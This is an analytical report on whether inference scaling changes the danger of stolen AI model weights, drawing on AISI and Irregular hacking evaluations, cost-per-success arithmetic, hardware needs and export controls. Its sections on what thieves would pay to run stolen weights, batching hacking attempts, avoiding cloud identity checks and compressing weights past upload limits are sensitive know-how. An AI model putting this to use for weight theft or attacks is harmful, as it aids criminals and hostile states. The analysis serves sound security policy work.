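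But the threshold argument can also weaken the motive for theft. If extra inference makes weaker models good enough, a would-be thief can use one of the many that anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap was shrinking. By the 0.7 rule, ten times the inference makes up for a fivefold shortfall in training compute, which is about a year's growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Making up for a full year's lag takes more inference than that, since the leaders also have better data and methods. But someone with twenty questions, who could close the gap by paying ten or even a hundred times more for each answer, has little reason to break into a well-defended company. Goemans and colleagues expect malicious users to turn to open-weight models for this reason, though they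 were comparing that route with tricking a closed model into helping.

For some purposes, stolen frontier weights are still more useful to a thief than open weights. The thief can give a stolen frontier model extra inference too, and it will then reach a level that no open-weight model reaches with any amount of inference. Erdil expects larger models to gain more as inference grows, because a smaller one is more likely to lose coherence over a long stretch of text or to miss complex patterns. For a fixed task, such as following a known procedure, the advantage disappears once an open-weight model can do the job. But the best available model stays valuable against an opponent who is also improving, as in an attack on a defended network. Inference scaling probably made the weights of weaker models more dangerous and the theft of the strongest ones less decisive for small-scale misuse.

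### Smaller files

Kidd's own post gives the third argument. He thought that inference scaling lets a developer reach a given ability with a smaller model, and that smaller models are easier to steal. (On balance he still worried less about reckless small groups, because of the running costs.)

The size of the file matters because one defence against theft is an upload limit, a cap on the total data that may leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes get out, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever route the attack took. The cap has to be well below the size of the weights but high enough for customers to receive their answers. Suppose a developer wants any theft over the network to take at least a month, and each parameter takes up one byte. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, Erdil's figure for GPT-4, allows a cap of 60 gigabytes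 a day. A model with 200 billion, his estimate for GPT-4o, allows less than 7 gigabytes a day. At about four bytes of text per token, a million customers would reach the smaller cap after receiving some 1,700 tokens each.

In 2024 the argument matched the facts. Language models had grown a thousandfold between GPT-1 and GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4, and then the leading ones shrank. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, though he thought his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. His reasons for the change included surging demand, which made cheap answers valuable, distillation from larger models, and inference scaling. A model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the customer sees has to produce tokens cheaply, which favours a smaller model. The pattern seems to have lasted into August 2025.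 Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI, short of time, built GPT-5 by doing a great deal of further training on a smaller model.

Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last. In December 2024 he put the chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4 at about 80%. Evidence from 2026 suggests that some developers did go back to large models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. Storing a fact that can't be worked out from other facts takes up parameters, so a model that knows more of them must be larger. Li asked up to 1,400 such questions of 93 open-weight models of known size, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, then fitted a line relating score to size and used it to estimate the closed models' sizes. Several closed models plausibly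 came out larger than any open one, though the estimates have a margin of about a factor of three either way. Thompson's public table of model sizes reproduces an estimate by Li that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was current in April 2026, has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, all well above GPT-4's size.

Some other developers seem to have kept their models small. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses a related method, which tests how well a model can continue famous texts such as religious works and classic novels. The method gives only lower bounds, which rise strongly from one generation to the next for some developers and stay under what looks like a strict ceiling for others. The size argument may therefore apply to only some companies' weights. A daily data cap that makes theft take a month would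 be about 320 gigabytes at the central estimate for GPT-5.5, nearly fifty times the allowance for GPT-4o.

Defenders can also tighten upload limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses much better than model weights, so a developer could compress what it sends to customers and set a stricter cap without cutting anyone off. The most capable models could also answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. But compression also shortens the transfer of stolen weights, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found. Upload limits also matter only for theft over a network. For an employee who can carry out a disk, it makes little difference whether the file is 200 gigabytes or 2 terabytes.

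A small model with more inference may also not fully match a large one. Li found that better methods fit skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not factual knowledge. Across 100 open-weight models, newer ones contained no more knowledge of obscure facts than older ones of the same size. A thief who takes the smaller file may get the reasoning and have to look up the facts. Kidd's comparison was with an equally able model that uses less inference, and a version of GPT-5.5 that used less inference would presumably be larger still. No developer has such a model to steal, so a thief in 2026 can take only the files that exist, and at some companies those have grown.

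## How much thinking a dangerous task needs

The two views differ first on how many answers the thief wants. A company selling the model's services needs billions, while someone trying to break into one hospital's network needs only a few good ones and can let the model think for a long time about each.

In Ord's cost equation, stealing a GPT-4-class model saves only about 1% of the total compute if the thief asks it ten billion questions at 100,000 tokens each. If the thief asks only 1,000 such questions, answering them takes 10³ questions × 10¹² FLOP per token × 10⁵ tokens per question = 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 10²⁵ for pre-training, so theft saves 99.999%. If the training run cost $78 million and a FLOP cost the same in training and inference, the thousand answers would cost $780.

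In the appendix to his Forethought essay, Ord noted that someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens, as many as it had read in pre-training, before the total changed appreciably. Someone with 1,000 questions could let it write about ten billion tokens on each before reaching that point.

The equation can't show how many tokens a dangerous task takes, or whether a model given that many will succeed. Both must be measured, and most of the best measurements come from hacking tests.

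### Hacking tasks with large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. The paper reports experiments AISI ran with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Testers usually cap the tokens, steps or money a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable. These caps used to matter little, because models lost track of their work or got stuck after a failure, so a bigger budget mostly made failed attempts more expensive. AISI and Irregular wanted to know whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025.

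Each organisation used some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in the model's work. No model can process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the record of earlier work. Irregular did something similar.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens, and the five after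 that another 100 million.

Even so, the attempts were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few. These prices are far below what 50 million tokens of new text would cost, probably because most of the tokens in such an attempt are text the model rereads at each step, which providers sell at a discount. If so, Ord's equation overstates the compute for these long attempts, since it counts every token as new work.

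A newer test, *CyberBinGym* (2026), found costs of the same order. In its tasks, an AI agent (a model that works through a task step by step with software tools) must turn a software patch into a working attack on the flaw that the patch repairs. On the most expensive class of flaws, OpenAI's Codex averaged about $54 and three and a half hours per attempt, while Claude averaged $30 and two and a half hours.

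Older models also gained from larger budgets in the March experiments, but less than newer ones. This weakens the argument that extra inference makes last year's weights worth stealing, because the models that can use a huge budget are mostly the newest. AISI couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, though models of different ages still differed when run in the same type of software. It also warned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

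### Paying for the failures

A model that succeeds once in sixty attempts looks harmless on a chart of success rates. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that it may not be, because a hacker can often try again. Irregular proposes to report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed:

Cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

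In one of Irregular's challenges, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. A leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt, or about $224 per success. In a second challenge, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at $40.18 per attempt, or about $965 per success. Irregular regards both tasks as practically solved.

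The $224 is an average. It pays for 59 attempts, which leave about a 36% chance that none succeeds. To be 95% sure of at least one success, a thief has to pay for about 175 attempts, which cost about $670.

The cost also depends on when the thief gives up on an attempt. With a very small token budget, few attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. Suppose a single task has AISI's example success rates and tokens cost $1 per million, near the top of what AISI paid. An attempt with 2 million tokens costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $40 on average. An attempt with 50 million tokens costs up to $50 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs up to $167. In this example,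 the thief should make many short attempts rather than fewer long ones.

Long attempts help on tasks like the 8% that AISI's models solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Attempts limited to 2 million tokens never succeed on such tasks, no matter how many are made.

Irregular thinks the measure suits criminals who can attack many systems, try again when they fail, and lose little by failing. Ten thousand successes at $224 each would cost $2.2 million, about 3% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so even a big criminal campaign can be small enough that stealing the model would save nearly the whole cost of training and running it. The measure is less useful for an intelligence service that wants to enter one well-defended network without anyone noticing. A failed attempt there may alert the defenders or close the way in, so the chance of success in the first few tries matters most.

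### Other fields, and longer tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarised tests in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, along with new analysis of AISI's hacking results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the full design in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it learned after every answer whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that its answer had been saved. It could revise its answer up to 999 times. The researchers then added AISI's existing data from two hacking tests, which brought the number of models to twelve.

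The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget beyond what published tests normally allow.

| Test | What it measures | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
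| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Answers to health questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The two software figures are small largely because testers already allow big budgets in software tests. AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25%. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

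AISI also turned the hacking results into time horizons. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models had an estimated horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May 2026. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in its set then took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had also deliberately kept the 2.5-million-token cap, because without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate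 a horizon.

AISI tests longer tasks on simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a company's protected database. AISI estimates this would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but some did with larger budgets. In May, AISI reported that a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Anthropic model also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

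An attempt of this length is still affordable. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's figures for a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. The cheapest of these models was the weakest on The Last Ones. A model that cost $85 per attempt and succeeded 3 times in 10 would cost about $283 per success on a task that takes an expert half a working week.

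### From human hours to tokens

The July study also gives a way to guess how many tokens an untested task needs. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and 78 of its own hacking tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens followed a power law, growing with human time raised to an exponent that AISI put at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many.

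As a guide, AISI wrote that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. These round numbers rise faster than the exponent allows. By the power law, a 40-hour week should take 13 to 40 times the tokens of an hour's work, or tens to hundreds of millions. The numbers would fit better if AISI had fitted human time as a power of tokens instead, because tokens would then rise with human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4. The horizon results also suggest a steeper rise, since a twentyfold increase in the budget lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. AISI describes the detailed work as forthcoming, and until it appears the exponent is a weak basis for long extrapolations.

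Estimates of the tokens needed for a week of expert work range from 60 million to billions. The Last Ones required 30 million tokens for 20 hours of work, which would become 60 million for 40 hours if tokens rose in simple proportion. Extending the horizon results gives about 250 million, and the figure in AISI's own guide is in the billions. One observation within this range comes from Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $85 per 100 million tokens, one attempt at a week's work would cost about $50 at the low end, $210 in the middle and $850 for each billion tokens at the high end. The thief's expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

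Long tasks change the result of Ord's equation more than hard questions do. The table shows the share of total compute that a thief saves by stealing the weights, based on his figures for a GPT-4-class model.

| Tokens per task | Share saved, 1,000 tasks | Share saved, 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a hard question) | 99.999% | 99% |
| 50 million (AISI's limit for hacking tasks) | 99.5% | 17% |
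| 1 billion (possibly a week's work) | 91% | 1% |

A thief who runs a thousand week-long jobs still saves nine tenths of the compute, but one who runs ten thousand saves only half. Ord's argument therefore applies to smaller operations than his example of a commercial service suggests. It covers a state that wants a stolen model to do the work of a few thousand engineers for a year, but it barely applies to a gang with a dozen targets.

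Human time predicts token use much less well for individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared engineers' ratings of how long 500 SWE-bench software problems should take to fix with the tokens that agents used on them. The rank correlation was weak (0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. In *CyberBinGym*, one agent, Kimi, spent more on problems of medium complexity than on the most complex ones.

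These results don't refute the power law. AISI used the cheapest successful attempt and a much wider range of task lengths, and a trend that is clear across tasks lasting from a minute to a day may not show up across tasks lasting from 15 minutes to two hours. But AISI itself reports wide variation around the trend and has tested it only in software and hacking, so a thief who used it to plan a budget could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

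### Where a model can't check its work

Extra tokens helped least on HealthBench. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and going up to 10 million added a third of a point. McFadyen and colleagues don't know why. The answers may depend on knowledge that the model either has or lacks, the AI grader may stop noticing improvements, or the researchers' software may suit the task badly.

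AISI's broader explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. In his February 2025 essay, Ord had similarly expected inference scaling to help most with tasks that have verifiable solutions. To spot other tasks that would benefit, he suggested looking for those that people need methodical reasoning or a long time to do.

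An experiment with 15 hard programming tasks shows how much checking matters. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same number of tokens. With 5,000 tokens, reasoning alone solved 73% of the tasks, making several attempts and keeping the best solved 78%, and a loop in which the model revised its code in response to feedback solved 93%. At 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback reached about 98% or more, while the other two had levelled off well below 100%. At 1,000 tokens, however, the loop did worse than several separate attempts.

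McFadyen and colleagues measured the same effect with questions that don't involve running a program. On Humanity's Last Exam, revising the answer added 25 points when the model learned after each answer whether it was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Most unsuccessful attempts on that test ended because the model kept giving the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens.

Separate attempts can help in medicine, but only if someone can recognise a good answer. When McFadyen and colleagues split the HealthBench budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A doctor might pick the right answer from the ten, but a thief who needed the model because he lacks medical knowledge might not. Another model can do some of the choosing, and in a small pilot this recovered much of the loss on some tests.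 On HealthBench, models also tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

The evidence from software is mixed. AISI's March study cited results from METR that suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading agents on a mixture of tasks and found that neither longer nor parallel attempts improved results effectively. Long attempts ran into a limit on how much context an agent could use well, and parallel attempts failed because the agents couldn't identify the correct one. AISI's condensing tool eases the first problem. Many hacking tasks avoid the second, because an agent can check whether it has broken in.

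Even with good feedback, agents' progress may slow sooner than people's. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on fourteen open-ended problems with automatic scoring, agents improved quickly at first and then so slowly that starting over worked better than continuing, while human contestants kept improving. METR (2026) describes a similar pattern, with agents ahead at low spending and people ahead at high spending. If this holds for the longest attacks, a thief who keeps multiplying the budget will eventually do better to hire a person than to spend more on running the model.

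### Hacking and biological weapons

The two kinds of misuse that people worry about most sit at opposite ends of this range. In hacking, the target's response shows whether an attack has worked, retries are often cheap, and the whole job can happen on a computer. Extra inference gives a model abilities there that it lacks at ordinary budgets, and the price is tens or hundreds of dollars. For this thief the claim that running costs protect the weights is wrong, at least at the prices that AISI and Irregular paid. (What it costs a thief to run the model on his own hardware is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

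Defenders may gain less than attackers from the same spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents' results on Cybench, which tests attacking, and BOTS v1, which tests investigating attacks. On Cybench, success rose with the money and tokens spent per task. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some of its rivals. Two tests are too few to establish a general rule about attack and defence.

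It is less clear whether the hacker needs stolen weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI figures in The Decoder, tasks that the models could solve reliably cost about $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hacker can attempt those tasks with an open-weight model. Stolen frontier weights keep their advantage on tasks at the limit of what any model can do, which are often long. Erdil expected larger models to gain more from extra inference. Ruiloba Portilla found this on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. Inference scaling therefore probably made stolen copies of the strongest weights more dangerous for hacking.

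These results all come from test ranges. None of the models were stolen, and the testers paid for access to most of them or got it from the developers. AISI's simulated companies are small and undefended, and the attacker starts out already inside. A real security team might have stopped an agent long before it used thirty million tokens. But AISI used simple software around the models, and a skilled attacker might get more out of them for the same money.

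Neither AISI study tested any step in making a biological weapon. HealthBench, the nearest in subject, covers advice to patients and doctors, so what follows is inference from the pattern of results. Someone trying to grow a dangerous organism can't check most of the model's advice on a computer. They have to run an experiment, which takes days or weeks, uses up materials and may attract attention. METR points out that the cost of an attempt should include such experiments as well as the tokens.

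Extra thinking can lower the cost per success when each attempt also requires expensive laboratory work. Irregular's encryption task cost $3.81 per attempt and had a 1.7% success rate, so each success cost about $224. If each attempt also needed $2,000 of laboratory work (an invented figure), the cost per success would be about $118,000, and tokens would make up 0.2% of it. Now suppose that using ten times as many tokens doubled the success rate. The cost per success would rise from $224 to about $1,120 for the hacking task alone, but fall from $118,000 to about $60,000 if the laboratory work were included. A would-be bioterrorist would therefore have good reason to let the model think for as long as it usefully can.

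We don't know how long that is. If biology behaves like HealthBench, extra thinking stops helping after a few thousand tokens, and an attacker mostly gets what the model learned in training. Such weights were dangerous before o1 because they were cheap to run, and they are about as dangerous now. Humanity's Last Exam gives some reason to doubt this, since models gained 8 points there from larger thinking budgets even when nobody told them whether they were right. Some biology questions are surely more like exam problems than like advice to a patient. But those models had learned a great deal in training, and a smaller model may lack the relevant facts.

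## Whether thieves can get the compute, and for how long that stops them

AISI and Irregular paid from under a dollar to about $100 per hacking attempt, but the companies they paid had already bought the machines, installed the model and filled the spare capacity with other customers' requests. Someone with stolen weights has to arrange all of this alone. They face a fixed cost to get the model running, which is the same for one question as for a thousand, and a further cost for each task.

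### Getting the model to run

The fixed cost comes from memory. To produce each token, a model reads the weights it needs for that token, which it can do quickly only if they sit in the fast memory attached to accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A thief therefore needs enough accelerators to hold the whole file.

The sizes of published models show how many chips a thief would need. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 128 for the text the model is working on. With the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, the same model needs 13 chips, or two servers in practice.

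When DeepSeek published the running costs of its service in early 2025, it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. A small customer who wants newer chips would probably pay more. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, a server with eight H200s costs $24 an hour, $576 a day and about $17,000 a month.

The largest closed models need more hardware. At Li's central estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, GPT-5.5 would fill at least nine such servers and cost $216 an hour, or about $156,000 a month. Given Li's interval for the model's size, the number could be anywhere from three servers to 26. The servers also need fast links between them, so not every cloud company could supply them.

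Thieves can also run a model without accelerators, but more slowly. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, so a machine with a terabyte of ordinary memory can run it at a few tokens per second. At five tokens per second, a 100,000-token answer takes five and a half hours. Answering 20 hard questions at that length would take less than five days on a home machine that no cloud company can see.

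### The cost of each further task

Once the model is running, what matters is how long the thief has to keep the machines. With d tasks of I tokens each, as in Ord's equation, the cost is

Cost = R × d × I ÷ (3,600 × b × s)

where R is the hourly rent, b is the number of tasks that run side by side, and s is the number of tokens per second that each one receives. Take 1,000 questions at 100,000 tokens each, on the $24 server, at 20 tokens per second. Asked one after another, they take 58 days and cost about $33,000. If the server works on 16 at a time without slowing down, they take under four days and cost about $2,100.

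Ord's equation gives a cost of $780 for the same thousand answers because it assumes that a FLOP costs a thief the same as it costs a developer. The gap between $780 and $33,000 comes from poor use of the machines. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the cost of training GPT-4.

### Why a developer's price is a poor guide

A developer's price per token is an unreliable estimate of a thief's cost, because the developer's profit raises the price and its greater efficiency than the thief's lowers it.

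On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's service ran on an average of about 227 servers, which cost $87,072 at $2 per chip per hour. If every token had sold at the list price of its R1 model, the day's income would have been $562,027, or about six and a half times the cost. Real income was lower because DeepSeek gave discounts and free access. A thief running stolen weights would avoid paying the developer's profit margin.

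But the servers generated 168 billion tokens that day, at a hardware cost of about 52 cents per million, because each one handled many people's requests at once, which is called batching. DeepSeek's users each received roughly 20 tokens per second. A thief who rented one of those servers and ran a single request at that speed would pay about $220 per million tokens, more than 400 times DeepSeek's cost. A lone user would get text faster than that, but even at four times the speed, each token would cost about 100 times what DeepSeek paid.

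Idle hardware adds to the cost difference. DeepSeek moved servers to research at night, when demand was low. A thief who rents by the month and uses the model for an hour a day pays for 24 hours of hardware time for each hour of use.

Model design also matters. Kimi K2 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models, which divide the weights into parts and send each token to only a few of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) points out that such models are less efficient at small scale because they have to route tokens and balance the load between the parts.

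Some list prices may also be below cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, warns that companies subsidise prices or set them for strategic reasons, so list prices "may sit far from cost". The prices independent companies charge to run open-weight models of similar size are a better guide, since anyone can offer the same model, and Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep the price close to the cost of the chips. But those companies have many customers, and a thief can match their costs only with a lot of work to run at once.

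### Four kinds of holder

A small group with a few thousand dollars can rent one server for a few days, which is enough for hundreds of long answers from a trillion-parameter model. Running a model of GPT-5.5's estimated size would cost the group more than $5,000 a day. The estimates that made inference look out of reach for such groups used prices from o3's larger ARC-AGI run. The group's main difficulties are that someone has to write or adapt software to run an unfamiliar model, and that a cloud company may ask who the customer is.

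A criminal business can keep its servers busy, which lowers its cost per task. The hacking attempts in *CyberBinGym* took two and a half to three and a half hours. A server that costs $24 an hour and runs 16 three-hour attempts at once completes 128 a day, at $4.50 each. The 175 attempts that give a 95% chance of success on Irregular's encryption task would take about a day and a half and cost around $800, even if each lasted three hours. An ordinary company could run the model at the same hourly cost, but it could hardly sell access openly, so it would lack the customers to keep its servers busy.

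A state that is short of chips by the standards of the leading countries still has far more than any criminal. It can run many copies of even the largest models and have its own engineers work on making them more efficient. Its shortage limits how much work it can do at once.

After a leak, nobody has to pay the fixed cost of running the model alone. Volunteers would write the software, and compressed versions would follow. A company in a country with lax enforcement could put the model online, batch thousands of people's requests, and sell answers to someone with $20 at close to the cost of the chips. Most people who download the file can't run it themselves, but the danger depends on the best-equipped user who means harm, and some of those who can run it are states and criminal businesses.

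| Holder | Compute within reach | What it could run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | One rented server for days, or a slow machine at home | Hundreds of long answers from a trillion-parameter model | Software, identity checks, the size of the largest models |
| Criminal business | A few servers for months | A hundred or more hacking attempts per server per day | Renting without attracting attention |
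| State short of chips | Thousands of accelerators or more | Many copies of any model | Other demands on the same chips |
| The public after a leak | Whatever any user owns or rents | Whatever the best-equipped user can | Almost none for that user |

### States and export controls

Kidd expected that if a state stole a model, a rival with more chips and power could still outcompete that state. China is the obvious test case because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022.

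Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces far less processing power than Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations that if Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2025, their combined processing power would equal 5.3% of what Nvidia produced that year. His chip count is at the high end of several estimates. Nvidia, which was arguing for permission to sell in China, told the US government that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced ones.

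China also uses many foreign chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute is rented abroad and another fifth comes from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026, and at a third when counting only the compute suited to training the most advanced models.

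On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre abroad if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, roughly equivalent to 760 H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule, and companies may also find ways round it. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese firms are exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China.

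The threshold is small for a company that wants to train a frontier model, but 760 H100s would give a thief a lot of capacity. Together they have about 61 terabytes of memory, enough to hold five copies of a model with 9.7 trillion parameters and leave some for processing. DeepSeek's figures give an idea of the output for a smaller model such as R1. Its servers each read and wrote an average of 3.4 billion tokens per day, so 760 chips, or 95 servers, could process about 325 billion. By AISI's rough guide, a week of expert work takes billions of tokens. At one billion per job, the cluster could attempt 325 such jobs a day, about as many as 2,000 people could. Many attempts would fail, and a much larger model might manage a tenth as many, but the cluster would still be useful to an intelligence service.

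Such a service probably wouldn't put stolen weights on a rented foreign machine anyway, because the machine's owner might notice. It would use chips at home, which the rental rule doesn't cover. The three biggest Chinese technology groups, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Huawei's newest commercial chips, the Ascend 950 series, are by some measures roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

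Export controls seem to hurt training more than use. Chinese laboratories have relied on Nvidia chips mainly for the intensive early stage of training. The founder of one firm that builds existing models into its products told AFP that such firms had felt little effect (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times). One founder's account is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a training run needs many thousands of linked chips for months, while a copy of a finished model needs a few servers. If so, the controls make theft more attractive, because they leave a state able to run a frontier model but not train one, which is the gap in Ord's dilemma.

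Running models at scale is still harder for a country short of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. China is also short of the fast memory that holds the weights. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI hardware to improve substantially by 2030, but expects export controls to hold back its most important ways of scaling up.

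Kidd's claim therefore holds for some contests between states and fails for others. At McGuire's ratio, the side with Nvidia's output has 19 times the processing power. By the 0.7 rule, using it all on inference is worth about an eightfold increase in training compute, or a little over a year of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024. This lead matters where more work brings more results, as in AI research or in searching a rival's software for flaws before the rival finds them. It matters much less where a task needs only a certain amount of compute, such as finding a way into one power grid, for which a few hundred chips may be enough however many the other side has. The side with more chips also uses most of them to serve paying customers.

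### How fast the cost falls

Leicht expected running costs to protect against small-scale misuse only temporarily. How long they do so depends on which price one follows, and the published estimates differ greatly.

Epoch AI has found the steepest price falls. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses such trends to answer Ord directly. It accepts that a user pays for inference on every task, but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given ability falls so fast.

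The price per token can mislead, because newer models often use more tokens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) therefore summarises a study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests, which accounts for the number of tokens used. That cost fell by a factor of 13 a year. The fall was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. In the paper's most striking example, reaching a certain score on hard science questions cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question.

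Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell more slowly, by five to ten times a year, from April 2024 to November 2025. They also found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by three to 18 times a year. Both can happen at once. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference. Running the best model then costs ten times as much as before, while matching last year's result costs a tenth of what it did.

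Zhu's index covers the whole market rather than its cheapest offers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months when cheap new models such as R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the price data, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen.

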